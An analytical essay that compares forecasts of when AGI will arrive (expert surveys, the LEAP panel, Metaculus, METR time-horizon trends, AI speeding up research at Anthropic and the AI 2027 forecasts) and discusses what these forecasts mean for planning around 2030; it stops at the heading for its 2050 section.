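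The 17-year gap between the two ways of asking is most of the 20 years between the planning horizons, even though the definition and the respondents' knowledge stayed the same. The same difference appeared in both 2016 and 2022, so it isn't a fluke of one survey. It also affects the forecast people get when they commission one. On this evidence, a ministry that asks how likely AGI is within its 20-year plan will get a more cautious answer than a journalist who asks the usual question of when AGI will come.

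Tom Adamczewski reanalysed these answers for AI Impacts to produce a single forecast. He pooled the HLMI and FAOL responses, reasoning that they describe nearly the same event and that the earlier, more exciting HLMI date had received far more coverage. He also took the median of the individual curves at each year instead of the average. The result is a 20% chance of full automation by 2048, 50% by 2073 and 80% by 2103.

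His change to the averaging did not correct an error, and he has very little confidence that it is an improvement. No method works well on such scattered answers. Averaging the years directly, for instance, would put the 50% date for FAOL about 784,000 years away, because a few respondents entered enormous numbers.

He is moderately confident about the pooling. Combining the two questions makes sense if both are imperfect measurements of one belief. If respondents had two different events in mind, the pooled date of 2073 doesn't describe either. The FAOL answers are awkward to pool in any case, because for the years 2080 and 2100 one large cluster of respondents is close to 0% and another is close to 100%, so a figure in the middle represents hardly anyone's view.

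Adamczewski's most useful addition is to show how widely respondents disagreed. The middle half gave full automation by 2048 anywhere from a 1% to a 60% chance. A planner who quotes 2047, 2073 or 2116 as "what AI researchers think" hides a disagreement among them as large as the gap between the planning horizons.

### A panel that forecasts its own agreement

LEAP surveys the same people every month. Its founding white paper, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), presents it as a way to track what experts and the public believe about AI and why. The experts are a broader group than people who publish AI papers. LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) included 277 experts: 63 computer scientists, 57 people from industry, 60 economists and 97 policy researchers at think tanks. It also included 58 superforecasters, who have unusually accurate records in forecasting tournaments, and about a thousand members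 of the public.

Between 20 April and 11 May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel how likely it was that, before 2100, more than half of the panellists would agree that AGI exists. It also asked in what year this would happen, if it did. Under the institute's demanding definition, a system is not AGI if it falls short in even one mainly non-physical occupation. The median expert gave a probability of 80% and, assuming it happens, a median year of 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Superforecasters also gave 80%, with a median year of 2047.

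The institute's summary gives 2050 as the experts' median date for AGI. That is easy to misread, because the 2050 date leaves out the 20% chance that agreement never comes this century. Including it gives:

P(agreement by 2050) = 0.80 × 0.50 = 0.40

So the experts put the chance by 2047 at about 40%, not 50%. The same multiplication gives 20% by 2039 and 60% by 2065. If the chance rises in a straight line between 2047 and 2065, it reaches 50% around 2057 or 2058. Superforecasters also put the chance by 2047 at about 40%.

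These figures are approximate because the median of a product needn't equal the product of the medians. Suppose there are three panellists:

| Panellist | Agreement before 2100 | By 2050, if before 2100 | By 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100% | 20% | 20% |
| B | 80% | 50% | 40% |
| C | 30% | 90% | 27% |
| Median | 80% | 50% | 27% |

Multiplying the two medians gives 40%, but the middle panellist's actual answer is 27%. The error would disappear in this example if the person who is surest of AGI also expected it soonest. Most people who are sure of AGI this century probably expect it earlier than those who doubt it, so 40% shouldn't be far off, though only the individual answers could confirm this.

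The event is also unusual because it is a change in the opinions of a few hundred people. They could agree years after the first qualifying system appears if they wait to see it at work in accounting firms and hospitals, or if they argue about whether it covers "every" occupation. They could also agree too early if a very impressive system persuades them before anyone has checked it occupation by occupation. Late agreement seems more likely with a definition this strict. For a planner who wants the date of the system itself, the panel's date is therefore probably somewhat late, though nobody has measured by how much.

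An earlier LEAP question, which described slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by the end of 2030, drew a similar objection. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel"*, a post on a discussion forum, criticised the institute's framing, partly because a forecast of what panellists will say is different from the probability of the outcome itself. Panellists could all be certain that 30% of the panel will choose "rapid" in 2030 without any of them giving rapid progress a 30% chance. The institute accepted the point and reworded its results, as the discussion under *Introducing LEAP* records. The AGI question is better built, because "more than half of the panel agrees" either happens or doesn't and so can have a probability, though that probability is still about what the panel will say.

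In the same wave, panellists also rated how important AI would be by 2040 on the Technological Richter Scale, which the statistician Nate Silver devised to rank inventions by their effect on society. Experts on average gave a 24% chance to level 9, a "technology of the millennium" like agriculture, and 11% to level 10, comparable to the rise of humans. That makes 35% by 2040, against roughly 20% for an agreed AGI by 2039. The comparison is rough, because the first figure is an average and the second comes from medians, but it suggests that many of these experts can imagine AI transforming society about as much as farming did before a majority of them would call any system AGI. A labour ministry that took the AGI date as the start of serious disruption would be misreading these experts.

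### Two lists of tests on Metaculus

Metaculus, a website where volunteers forecast events, has two long-running questions about "general AI", one with a weaker definition and one with a stronger one. Each has well over a thousand forecasters. In the second half of 2026, the median forecast for the weaker version was September 2027, with the middle half of the probability between September 2026 and November 2029. For the stronger version, the median was November 2030, with the middle half between March 2028 and October 2036.

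Both questions define AGI by a list of tests that a single system must pass. The weaker version requires the system to pass a fairly simple Turing test, do well on a set of language puzzles and the mathematics section of an American college entrance exam, and learn the old video game Montezuma's Revenge. The stronger version, Matthew Barnett's *When will the first general AI system be devised* (2020), opened to forecasts in August of that year. It begins with a two-hour Turing test in which the judges try to expose the machine and can send it pictures and sound. Longterm Wiki lists the other requirements as robotic abilities and high scores on two benchmarks, MMLU (exam questions from many subjects) and APPS (programming problems).

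The stronger list omits the video game in the weaker one, so the weaker milestone doesn't logically have to come first, though forecasters expect it to.

80,000 Hours thinks the stronger list is both too strict and too loose as a test for AGI. The list includes robotics, which lags behind the rest of AI, so a system that could do every remote job might fail. It also doesn't test whether a system can carry out long projects or have original scientific ideas, so a system could pass and still be unable to do most remote jobs. Both questions also require that someone "devised, tested, and publicly announced" the system, so the date could come later than the technology if the company that built it had no interest in running a two-hour Turing test.

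The gap between the median dates for the weaker and stronger definitions has been shrinking. In October 2025 the medians were August 2027 and October 2033, a little over six years apart. In an earlier set of Metaculus forecasts from 2026 they were June 2028 and February 2033, less than five years apart, and in the later set they are just over three years apart. The weaker definition's date moved later and then back, ending almost where it began, while the stronger definition's date moved three years earlier. The medians don't show whether forecasters increasingly expect fast progress in general or changed their minds about robots in particular.

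Another Metaculus question has a median of 28 months for the time from weak AGI to the first superintelligence. Adding that to the weak AGI median of September 2027 gives January 2030, ten months before the median for the stronger kind of general AI. Medians don't add exactly, and only 357 people answered the superintelligence question, against about 1,900 for the stronger AGI question. Robotics may also explain some of the mismatch, if forecasters imagine a superintelligence that still has no good hands. Still, timetables that combine medians from separate questions will fairly often contain contradictions like this.

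Metaculus forecasters also expect the economy to still be recognisable soon after AGI. Their median forecast for world economic growth five years after AGI is 7.4% a year, roughly double the usual rate, and they expect about 40% of American adults still to have jobs. Only about thirty people answered each question, so these forecasts deserve little weight. But they do show that a forecaster can date AGI to 2030 and full automation much later without contradiction.

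### Changing the words and changing the people

Almost any two of these dates differ in several ways at once. The comparisons in the table hold as much as possible fixed.

| What changes | What stays the same | Dates | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every task or every occupation | Survey, population, month | 2047 and 2116 | 69 years |
| Supplying a year or a probability | Survey, milestone (HLMI), month | 2040 and 2057 | 17 years |
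| One year of news | Survey, milestone (HLMI) | 2060 and 2047 | 13 years |
| Weaker or stronger list of tests | Website, time of forecast | 2027 and 2030 | 3 years |
| Experts or superforecasters | LEAP's question, month | 2050 and 2047 | 3 years |

The first and fourth rows both measure the effect of changing the milestone within one community, yet one effect is over twenty times the other. There is therefore no general rule for how many years a stricter definition adds. The Metaculus forecasters expect AI to be improving very fast around 2030, so an extra requirement adds little time to their forecast. Many of the AI researchers surveyed in 2023 expected slow progress for the rest of the century, and the FAOL question probably also made them think of harder cases.

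Forecasts also differ between groups that use the same definition. 80,000 Hours collected three groups' forecasts for Metaculus's stronger definition. In 2022, 33 superforecasters gave it a 25% chance by about 2048. In 2023 Samotsvety, a team of very successful forecasters with a particular interest in AI, gave it about 28% by 2030, which implies 25% by around 2029. As of the second half of 2026, Metaculus forecasters gave it a 25% chance by 2028. The definition doesn't explain the roughly two-decade gap between the superforecasters and the other two groups. Some of the gap arose because the superforecasters answered before ChatGPT was released, and some because people who expect a lot from AI are more likely to spend time forecasting it.

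Even with a perfect definition, forecasters would still disagree by about 20 years, the gap between 2030 and 2050. But the researcher survey shows that a change of wording can produce a gap that wide among people who agree.

Comparisons are hardest to interpret when both the definition and the respondents differ, and these are the comparisons that appear most often in the news. LEAP's definition looks easier to meet than HLMI, since it leaves out physical work and allows the machine to cost five times as much as a person. Yet LEAP's experts give a 50% chance of meeting it by the late 2050s, about ten years *later* than the researchers surveyed in 2023 gave for HLMI, even though LEAP's experts had seen two and a half more years of rapid progress. Some of the gap may come from the form of the question, the requirement that a majority of panellists agree, and the make-up of the panel (over half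 were economists and think-tank staff in its second wave), but nobody can say how much each contributes.

Surveys use the label HLMI for different milestones. In AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*, it means AI that is better than humans at every *cognitive* task, and the people who had volunteered forecasts for 2025 gave a median of 2030. That is 17 years earlier than the 2047 of Grace and colleagues, but the gap does not show that opinion moved that far, because the volunteers were dating a milestone without physical work and had chosen to take part in a survey about AI progress. *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) reported a median of 2040–2050 for "high-level machine intelligence" from a survey in 2012 and 2013. It defined the term as a machine that could do most human professions at least as well as a typical person, which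 is much easier than doing every task better and more cheaply, as Grace and colleagues require. Because these two surveys, ten years apart, gave similar dates for different events under the same name, comparing them makes expert opinion look more stable than it was.

### How well these groups have predicted AI

These forecasts are only as reliable as the judgement behind them, and nobody can yet score a forecast for 2050. Sarma and colleagues list the shortage of resolved forecasts among the field's main weaknesses. However, the groups that made these long-term forecasts also made short-term ones that can be scored, and most of those predicted slower progress than occurred.

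LEAP's experts were especially inaccurate about programming. In late 2025 the panel forecast the best AI score on the hard section of LiveCodeBench Pro, a set of difficult programming problems. The median expert expected 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, GPT-5.2 scored 33% within weeks of the survey closing. The institute said its experts were underestimating progress, as domain experts and superforecasters had on three benchmarks it studied earlier.

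A reader of that article pointed out that the leap was smaller than it looks. The test had only 15 problems. The four best earlier models had each solved one, and between them they had solved three. GPT-5.2 solved five, four more than any earlier model, but the number of problems that at least one AI could solve may have grown by only two. Small tests can mislead in this way. The forecast was still wrong, though, because it was about the best single score.

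The panel's next miss became apparent before the survey closed. In the spring of 2026, the median expert predicted that by the end of the year AI would complete 3.4-hour software tasks with 80% reliability, up from 1.5 hours when the survey opened. On 8 May, three days before it closed, METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for an early version of Anthropic's Mythos. Nearly all the growth that experts had expected over eight months became public in under three weeks.

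The largest error was in mathematics. In December 2024, AI Impacts ran another wave of its researcher survey, with more than 1,000 respondents. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, reports that their median date for AI to solve a famous open problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem, was about 2054. Todd notes that AI seems to have solved one of these problems, Navier–Stokes, in September 2026, and that by October it had solved hundreds of other important open problems. LEAP's experts did rather better in 2025, giving a 60% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem, or substantially help to, by 2040. Their event was easier, and its happening early doesn't make a 60% forecast wrong, but they evidently didn't expect it so soon.

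Todd also found that superforecasters and the public underestimated progress most, while AI experts did somewhat better. The heads of AI companies were slightly too optimistic, as what they promised in six months generally took six to eighteen. Todd sat on the LEAP panel himself and was more bullish than most of it, but he still underestimated progress. He expected AI to score 32% on the FrontierMath test by the end of 2026, but it had reached 94% by September.

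Forecasters also underestimated revenue. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have combined annualised revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, but Todd puts it at $100 billion by July. The error was smaller for AI use at work, where most forecasters thought AI would assist with 4% of tasks by the end of 2025 and the figure was 5.7%.

All this may not change a forecast of 2050 much, because someone can be badly wrong about benchmarks and still be right about the economy. There is some support for this in the record so far. Most forecasters expected no large effect on GDP or employment by now, and Todd agrees that there hasn't been one. A milestone such as FAOL also depends on the last occupations that machines master, and solving a mathematics problem is weak evidence that a machine can do nursing.

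This support is weaker than it seems, however. Predicting little economic change over a year or two is nearly always safe, and someone who expects AGI in 2030 would have made the same prediction, so getting it right doesn't show that a forecaster is a good judge of the 2040s.

Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* found that people who expected HLMI by 2030 and people who expected it later were about equally good at predicting the year's benchmark scores. The later group did slightly better, but the difference could easily be chance. The two groups are divided over what benchmark gains lead to. Eli Lifland, a co-author of *AI 2027*, and Ege Erdil, who argues that AGI is decades away, could agree on next year's scores and still disagree about whether they will lead to rapid automation of research and then of everything else.

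These misses cast more doubt on predicted dates for what AI *can* do. HLMI and the Metaculus tests are about ability, and LEAP's AGI largely is too. If a group has repeatedly predicted that abilities in programming, long software tasks and mathematics would arrive later than they did, its longer-range forecasts of ability are probably too late as well, unless it had a separate reason to expect a stall. LEAP's experts have changed their views only slightly. Over the nine months in which AI overtook many of their predictions, their average rating of AI's importance by 2040 rose from 7.86 to 8.06 on Silver's ten-point scale. Superforecasters, who had started lower, raised theirs by twice as much.

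## Planning for AGI around 2030

Forecasters have mostly underestimated AI, which is a reason to move dates earlier but not to pick any particular year. People who plan for 2030 usually rely on a more specific argument with four premises. The first is that AI is getting better at the tasks that make up AI research, on a measurable trend. The second is that the inputs behind the trend (computing power, money and researchers) can keep growing fast until about 2030 but not much longer. The third is that the level of ability that matters is close enough to reach by then. The fourth is that AI that does AI research will speed up the remaining progress.

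Someone can accept some of these premises and still reject the date. If the trend and the limit on inputs are real but the threshold is much further off, progress would slow before AI reached it, and the wait after 2030 could be very long.

### The trend in task length

Forecasters most often cite METR's time horizon, which measures tasks by how long they take skilled people. The horizon at 50% reliability was about an hour in March 2025. Kinniment and colleagues found that by November 2026, public models had reached up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. On METR's coding and optimisation tasks, the models usually matched or beat the skilled people who had tried them.

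Even people who follow the trend closely have been too cautious. In January, when the record was about five hours, Cotra predicted that it would reach 24 hours by the end of the year, a little above the old trend (*I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, 2026). Within weeks, METR estimated 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, a clear increase of uncertain size. The 95% confidence interval was wide, from 5.3 to 66 hours, because METR's tests contained few very long tasks and the model was close to the top of the scale.

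A more serious difficulty is that a computer can check the results of most of these tasks. Companies train models by reinforcement learning, which rewards successful attempts and so works best where success is easy to recognise. METR also tried tasks that call for judgement. In one, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), models designed new tests of AI, and METR's staff considered none of them useful. In another, models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Epoch AI likewise found that the recent acceleration was concentrated in programming and mathematics.

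The horizon can vary greatly with the kind of task. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* puts it about 20 times higher on software tasks especially easy to check than on METR's set; the writer had expected a factor of four. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared horizons extrapolated from METR's data with figures that OpenAI and Google published about AI use inside their own companies. At 80% reliability, the extrapolations were 33 times as long as OpenAI's real horizon and 41 times as long as Google's. OpenAI's horizon also grew much more slowly between June and October than the extrapolations did.

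Defenders of the premise can answer that it concerns AI research, and that a lot of AI research can be checked. Researchers can measure whether code runs faster or whether a new training method lowers the error rate. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a small trial with only one task, making a training script run faster, which is very easy to check. METR randomly assigned participants either Claude Opus 4.6 or the later Claude Fable 5 and gave them eight hours of their own working time. Those with Fable 5 reached the other group's eight-hour result after about 4.4 hours, a speed-up of 1.8 times from changing the model alone.

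But Naam's data come from research work inside AI companies, so this answer doesn't explain them away. The trend is well supported for programming and optimisation, but there is little published evidence on choosing which problem to work on, and what there is looks much less impressive.

### Why the inputs point to 2030

No input can grow several-fold every year for long. If an industry uses 1% of a fixed resource and triples its use annually, it will use all of it in a little over four years. AI companies began with tiny shares of the world's chips, electricity, investment and technical talent, so for a long time they could grow quickly by taking a larger share. As those shares become large, growth gets harder because it depends more on increasing the total supply. Chip factories and power stations take years to build, and good researchers take longer to train.

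The problem is easiest to see in revenue. Todd calculates in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that the revenue of the leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2 times in 2024, 4.7 times in 2025 and at an annual rate of 8 times in early 2026. Revenue pays for computing power, so this growth helps sustain the trend. The table starts from Todd's figure of $100 billion a year for OpenAI and Anthropic in July 2026 and projects it forward at each of these rates. For comparison, world output is roughly $120 trillion a year.

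| Growth per year | Revenue in mid-2028 | Revenue in mid-2030 | Passes present world output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.2 times | $1 trillion | $10 trillion | 2032 |
| 4.7 times | $2.2 trillion | $49 trillion | Early 2031 |
| 8 times | $6.4 trillion | $410 trillion | Late 2029 |

Even on the slowest of these paths, two companies would have combined revenue equal to about a twelfth of world output by mid-2030. Growth on all of these paths has to slow before then or not long after, unless AI has already transformed the economy.

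Slower growth in computing power would probably mean slower progress. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) sets out a simple model in which the time horizon depends on computing power and algorithms, and researchers need computing power for the experiments that improve algorithms. In this model, the growth rate of the horizon is proportional to the growth rate of computing power, so if computing power grows half as fast, the horizon takes twice as long to double.

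Suppose the threshold is ten doublings away in December 2026 and the horizon doubles every seven months, as it did between 2019 and 2025. Almost seven doublings are complete by December 2030, and at an unchanged pace the rest take 22 months, until October 2032. If computing power grows half as fast from the end of 2030, the remaining doublings take until August 2034, and if it grows a quarter as fast, they take until April 2038. But at the recent pace of 3.6 months per doubling, all ten are complete by December 2029, before the slowdown would begin.

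The year 2030 is a natural end point for a plan because by around then, either AGI will have arrived or planners will know that the rapid growth in inputs has ended. In both cases, they will need a new plan. The chance of AGI in any given year should be highest while inputs are still growing fast and lower afterwards, as in Kokotajlo's forecast from early 2026.

The date is only approximate, and the slowdown could start earlier. *METR Time Horizons*, a post from early 2026, argued that time horizons were growing tenfold a year partly because companies were moving computing power into reinforcement learning. The easy gains would end once reinforcement learning took a sizeable share of spending, probably in 2026 or 2027. A doubling time of 3.6 months is still tenfold growth a year, so the predicted slowdown hadn't appeared by November, though it still may.

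The limits could also arrive later. A company whose AI is very profitable can pay for more factories, and AI might help design and build them. The compute model also rules out by assumption a case that many planners for 2030 consider likely, in which AI improves its own software fast enough for progress to keep accelerating on the same chips.

### How far away the threshold is

People who plan for AGI around 2030 usually mean AI that can take over software engineering or research at an AI company, rather than AI that can do every job. They use this threshold because they expect AI that can do the other jobs to follow quickly.

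One candidate threshold is the level Kokotajlo chose in April 2026 for an Automated Coder, a horizon of one year of human work at 80% reliability. GPT-6 Astra's horizon at that reliability was 70 minutes in September 2026. A working year is about 2,000 hours, so Astra was almost eleven doublings short. At the recent pace of 3.6 months per doubling, AI would reach the threshold in late 2029. At seven months per doubling, it would do so in late 2032, after the inputs may have begun to slow.

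Naam's figures would push the date back. If the horizon on real work is 33 times shorter, AI needs five more doublings. At the faster pace those take 18 months, which puts the date in 2031. He also finds that the gap is widening, which would make the date later still. But a company that can split year-long projects into smaller, checkable pieces may be able to automate the work before an AI can pass for a human engineer on a whole project.

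Before Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.2, the strongest public model, METR (2026) called it a substantial step beyond Fable 5.1 on checkable tasks. METR was uncertain but thought the model was unlikely to be able to fully automate AI research and development. It formed that view in September, before it finished a much deeper investigation of what was happening inside Anthropic.

### AI that speeds up AI research

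METR published the results of that investigation on 5 November 2026, after spending 11 weeks studying Anthropic's internal data and interviewing its staff. 凤凰网's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), an article on a Chinese news site, gives the main figures. Anthropic combines its models' scores on many tests into a single index. The index rose about 15 points a year before October 2025 and has risen about 29 points a year since then, or 1.9 times as fast, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Under other assumptions about how difficult the tests are, the factor ranged from 1.1 to 2.9.

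METR concluded that faster growth in training compute could not explain the acceleration. It guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of it by October 2026, but stressed how uncertain this estimate was. Other causes probably mattered more when the acceleration began.

Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains why researchers must speed up by much more than a factor of two for overall progress to double. Progress comes from more computing power and from better software. If each normally supplies half, and computing power keeps growing at its old rate, software has to improve three times as fast for the total to double. If software normally supplies two-thirds, it has to improve 2.5 times as fast. Allowing for doubt about how much of the acceleration is due to AI, Cotra uses a range of two to three.

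Better software in turn requires both researchers' labour and computing power for experiments. Cotra assumes that the two matter equally, in the form that economists call Cobb–Douglas:

software progress = √(labour × experimental compute)

If experimental compute stays the same, labour must rise fourfold to double software progress and ninefold to triple it. Ideas also get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, which happens sooner when progress is faster. Cotra therefore arrives at a labour speed-up of around ten, with wide uncertainty. Anthropic's staff informally put it at about 12.

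Those staff reports are weak confirmation, since people tend to overrate how much AI helps them. The required speed-up also depends on the square root. If labour were the more important of the two inputs, a much smaller speed-up would be enough. Still, most reasonable assumptions require a large one, and a company whose researchers work several times faster than before is in a new situation.

The public can't check the most important evidence. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative from the published version, on the grounds that it could help competitors. METR adds that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations. The removed material includes the reasons for ruling out training compute, so readers can't use the published version to check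 Tadepalli's suspicion that computing power for experiments drove the acceleration.

The analysis of possible bottlenecks is also missing. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that METR saw no bottleneck or strong diminishing returns that would stop further acceleration. Mowshowitz also notes that a single jump, with no lasting change of pace, could explain the data from released models alone. The internal models make that explanation hard to defend.

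Even a real doubling doesn't guarantee that the feedback will keep getting stronger. Davidson says many new algorithms may work, or be discoverable, only at larger training scales. If so, the limit on inputs would apply to automated researchers too, and even thousands of them would run short of good ideas as soon as computing power stopped growing. He counts METR's failure to find bottlenecks as evidence against this. He also points out that some recent progress, as with reinforcement learning, came from easier gains, not more effort.

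This premise is much better supported than it was at the start of 2026, though one year at one company does not establish a general rule.

### *AI 2027* and its grade

The AI Futures Project is the best case to follow in detail because it has built its forecasts on all four premises and published its revisions. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), a podcast interview, Lifland says that plenty of people claimed AI might take over, but hardly anyone had worked through how events would unfold. The team began by writing a scenario one period at a time until it reached an ending, then threw the draft away and did it again. In *AI 2027* (2025), Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues say they drew on trends, war games, expert feedback and experience at OpenAI, and aimed for predictive accuracy.

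A large part of the value of a scenario with this many dated details is that people can check it against events and find it wrong. In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) estimated in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that progress on the scenario's quantitative measures was at about 65% of the predicted pace. By July, with more data, their preliminary figure was 75%.

The average covers very different results. The scenario predicted that by mid-2025 AI would score 85% on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs, but the best actual score was 74.5%. OpenAI's annual revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly more than the predicted $18 billion, but its valuation reached $500 billion several months later than predicted. AI's speed-up of AI research was well behind the prediction, largely because the forecasters had lowered their estimate of how much AI was already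 speeding up research at the start of 2025.

The percentage also depends on how Lifland and Kokotajlo average the predictions. They get 58–66% when they group the predictions by category, 75% when they average individual predictions, and 84% when they take their median. They prefer the grouped figures.

In the scenario, AI goes from full automation of coding to superintelligence during 2027. At 65% of that pace, this would happen between late 2027 and mid-2029. Lifland and Kokotajlo expected growth in training compute and in the human workforce to slow, but adjusting for this only moved the period to between mid-2028 and mid-2030.

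### From faster coding to a date

The group also has a mathematical model, which it rebuilt in December 2025. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) reports that the new version predicted full automation of coding about three to five years later than the old one. A major reason was that the forecasters now expected less acceleration from AI before coding was fully automated.

In April 2026, Kokotajlo and colleagues reversed course and moved their forecasts earlier, citing METR's faster trend, the growing use of coding agents, and the lower requirement for an Automated Coder. Lifland's median for that milestone moved from early 2032 to mid-2030. Their medians for TED-AI moved about a year and a half earlier.

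By August they preferred a method that avoids asking how long a task an Automated Coder must be able to do. It starts from uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers. An uplift of 1 means no help, so the method tracks uplift minus one and assumes that this quantity doubles at a steady rate:

time to Automated Coder = doubling time × log₂((final uplift − 1) / (present uplift − 1))

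According to AI Futures Project, Kokotajlo's median estimates were a present uplift of 2, a doubling time of five months and a final uplift of 20. Uplift minus 1 therefore has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.25 doublings, or about 21 months, and gives a date of May 2028.

The result depends more on the present uplift than on the final uplift. Raising the final uplift from 20 to the full model's figure of 32 adds less than four months. METR had measured a present uplift between 1.04 and 1.2, but thought this was too low because people who expected AI to be useful were less willing to take part. Anthropic's staff reported an average of 4. Starting from 1.2 gives a date of May 2029, while starting from 4 gives autumn 2027.

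The doubling time depends on the same staff surveys, in which reported uplift rose from 1.25 to 4 in seven months. Taken literally, that is a doubling every two months. The forecasters lengthened it to 3.5 months because one unusually strong model had come out near the end of the period, and Kokotajlo lengthened it again out of respect for colleagues who thought progress was slower. They argue that a constant bias in the surveys wouldn't change the trend much. But a growing bias would, and the staff of an AI company might well become more enthusiastic about AI over time.

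The full model combined this method with METR's time horizons and AI companies' revenue. All three methods gave similar dates, which encouraged the forecasters. But they had chosen the settings for each method themselves, and they admitted they might have unconsciously leaned towards what they already believed.

Their dates for an Automated Coder, assuming that AI advances as fast as is technically feasible, were as follows in August 2026.

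| Forecaster | 10% chance by | 50% chance by | 90% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | January 2027 | November 2027 | April 2030 |
| Halstead | January 2027 | January 2029 | January 2050 |
| Lifland | June 2027 | January 2030 | October 2070 |

The three forecasters use the same model and evidence. The early ends of their ranges are within five months of each other, but the late ends are forty years apart. Lifland allowed more room for mistakes in the model and for shortages of training data, which the model doesn't represent separately. Forecasts of this one, fairly narrow milestone include both 2030 and 2050.

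### The November 2026 revision

Less than three months later, METR found a larger speed-up than these forecasts had expected. Lifland and colleagues calculated that AI was speeding up progress at Anthropic by a factor of 1.7. This fits METR's figures, since 80% of an increase of 0.9 is about 0.7. Even under Kokotajlo's August settings, the chance of so large a speed-up by November had been below 4%. It also came about five months earlier than in *AI 2027*, although events had lagged behind that scenario since its publication. In December 2025 the forecasters had moved their dates later, partly because they doubted that AI would help this much this early.

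In August, Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, had put the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher before 2029 at 50%. They used several calculations to support their new date of 2027, which assumes no deliberate slowdown.

| Method | Date for a Superhuman AI Researcher |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent improvement in AI's research taste, its judgement about which experiments are worth running | July or September 2027 |
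| Extend the speed-up that staff report | Mid-2028 |
| Extend Anthropic's figures on how much of its research AI handles | Late 2027 |
| Extend the growing speed-up from each added point on a capability index | July or December 2027 |
| Davidson's simple feedback model, if software improvements alone can sustain the feedback | During 2027 |
| The full model, keeping only simulated futures with a 1.7-fold speed-up in November 2026 | February 2027 |

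The six rows are not fully independent, because most of the methods use METR's estimate or Anthropic's own data, and an error in either would affect several rows at once. The last row has a further weakness because it keeps only futures to which the model had assigned a very low probability, and the forecasters don't yet know why the model was wrong. When they also required a speed-up of 1.2 in May 2026, to match the slower start, the predicted date became later.

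On the other hand, the first four methods assume that automation will bring no further acceleration. If AI speeds up research more as it improves, they underestimate the pace of progress. So the forecast depends on the present pace lasting about a year and on current measurements showing roughly what they appear to show, but not on an explosive feedback loop.

The next table sets the group's milestones side by side.

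| Forecast | Automated Coder | TED-AI | Superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| *AI 2027*, the scenario (April 2025) | Early 2027 | During 2027 | End of 2027 |
| Kokotajlo's medians, start of 2026 | Late 2029 | December 2030 | About a year after coding is automated |
| Lifland's medians, start of 2026 | Early 2032 | Between the other two | About two years after coding is automated |
| Kokotajlo's medians, August 2026 | November 2027 | Around the start of 2029 | No earlier than TED-AI |
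| The whole group, November 2026 | No later than the Superhuman AI Researcher, so probably by the end of 2027 | 35–65% chance before 2028 | About a year away on Davidson's model, if software alone is enough |

Someone who doubts that automated research will produce most of the remaining progress can accept the forecast date for an Automated Coder and still expect TED-AI decades later.

Mowshowitz agrees with the direction of the November revision but puts the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%. He would be surprised, though not shocked, if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028. He notes that small differences in acceleration produce large differences in arrival dates, and that some people now treat superintelligence in 2027 as the expected outcome when it is only a possibility. His caution seems right, given how much depends on one investigation of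 one company. But even on his forecast, 2030 looks late for this milestone, and a plan that begins its serious work in 2029 would be a poor one.

### Plans for 2030 that don't forecast AGI

Many organisations plan around 2030 without believing that AGI will exist by then. They want a date when present budgets and laws will still matter but AI will have changed a good deal.

LEAP's question about the end of 2030 describes three scenarios for AI progress. In the slow scenario, AI can write a literature review as well as a capable doctoral student and complete about half of the freelance software jobs that would take an experienced person eight hours. It rarely finds new solutions to difficult problems, and household robots are slow and need help. The moderate scenario goes further in each area. In the rapid scenario, AI is better than any human software engineer and does years of research in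 days or weeks. The panel expects AGI around the middle of the century, so its members can take the question seriously without expecting AGI by 2030.

Some critics complained that even the slow scenario comes close to AGI, which leaves no option for people who expect AI to stay roughly as it was in 2025. The complaint is reasonable under a loose definition of AGI, because the scenario includes research, writing, travel planning and housework. But the scenario falls far short of LEAP's own definition, since a system that fails half of all day-long software jobs can't do 90% of the tasks in every desk occupation. Events have also weakened the complaint, because the best public models had passed the slow scenario's eight-hour mark on checkable software tasks by 2026, four years early, though a robot that can reliably unload a stranger's dishwasher is still some way off.

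Governments write such scenarios to test policies. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, has set out four possible courses for AI up to 2030, in which progress stalls, slows, continues or accelerates. In 2023, the British Government Office for Science wrote five scenarios for 2030, including one in which AI disappoints its users and investors. Officials can check whether a proposed law would still work in each scenario, and keep the laws that do well in several. They can do this without first agreeing on a median date for AGI or on what AGI means.

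Presenting four scenarios as a set makes them look equally likely, and officials can easily prepare for whichever one they find most comfortable. Evidence such as METR's should change how much attention each scenario gets. After November 2026, a ministry needs a reason to spend as much time preparing for a stall before 2030 as for an acceleration.

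## Planning for AGI around 2050

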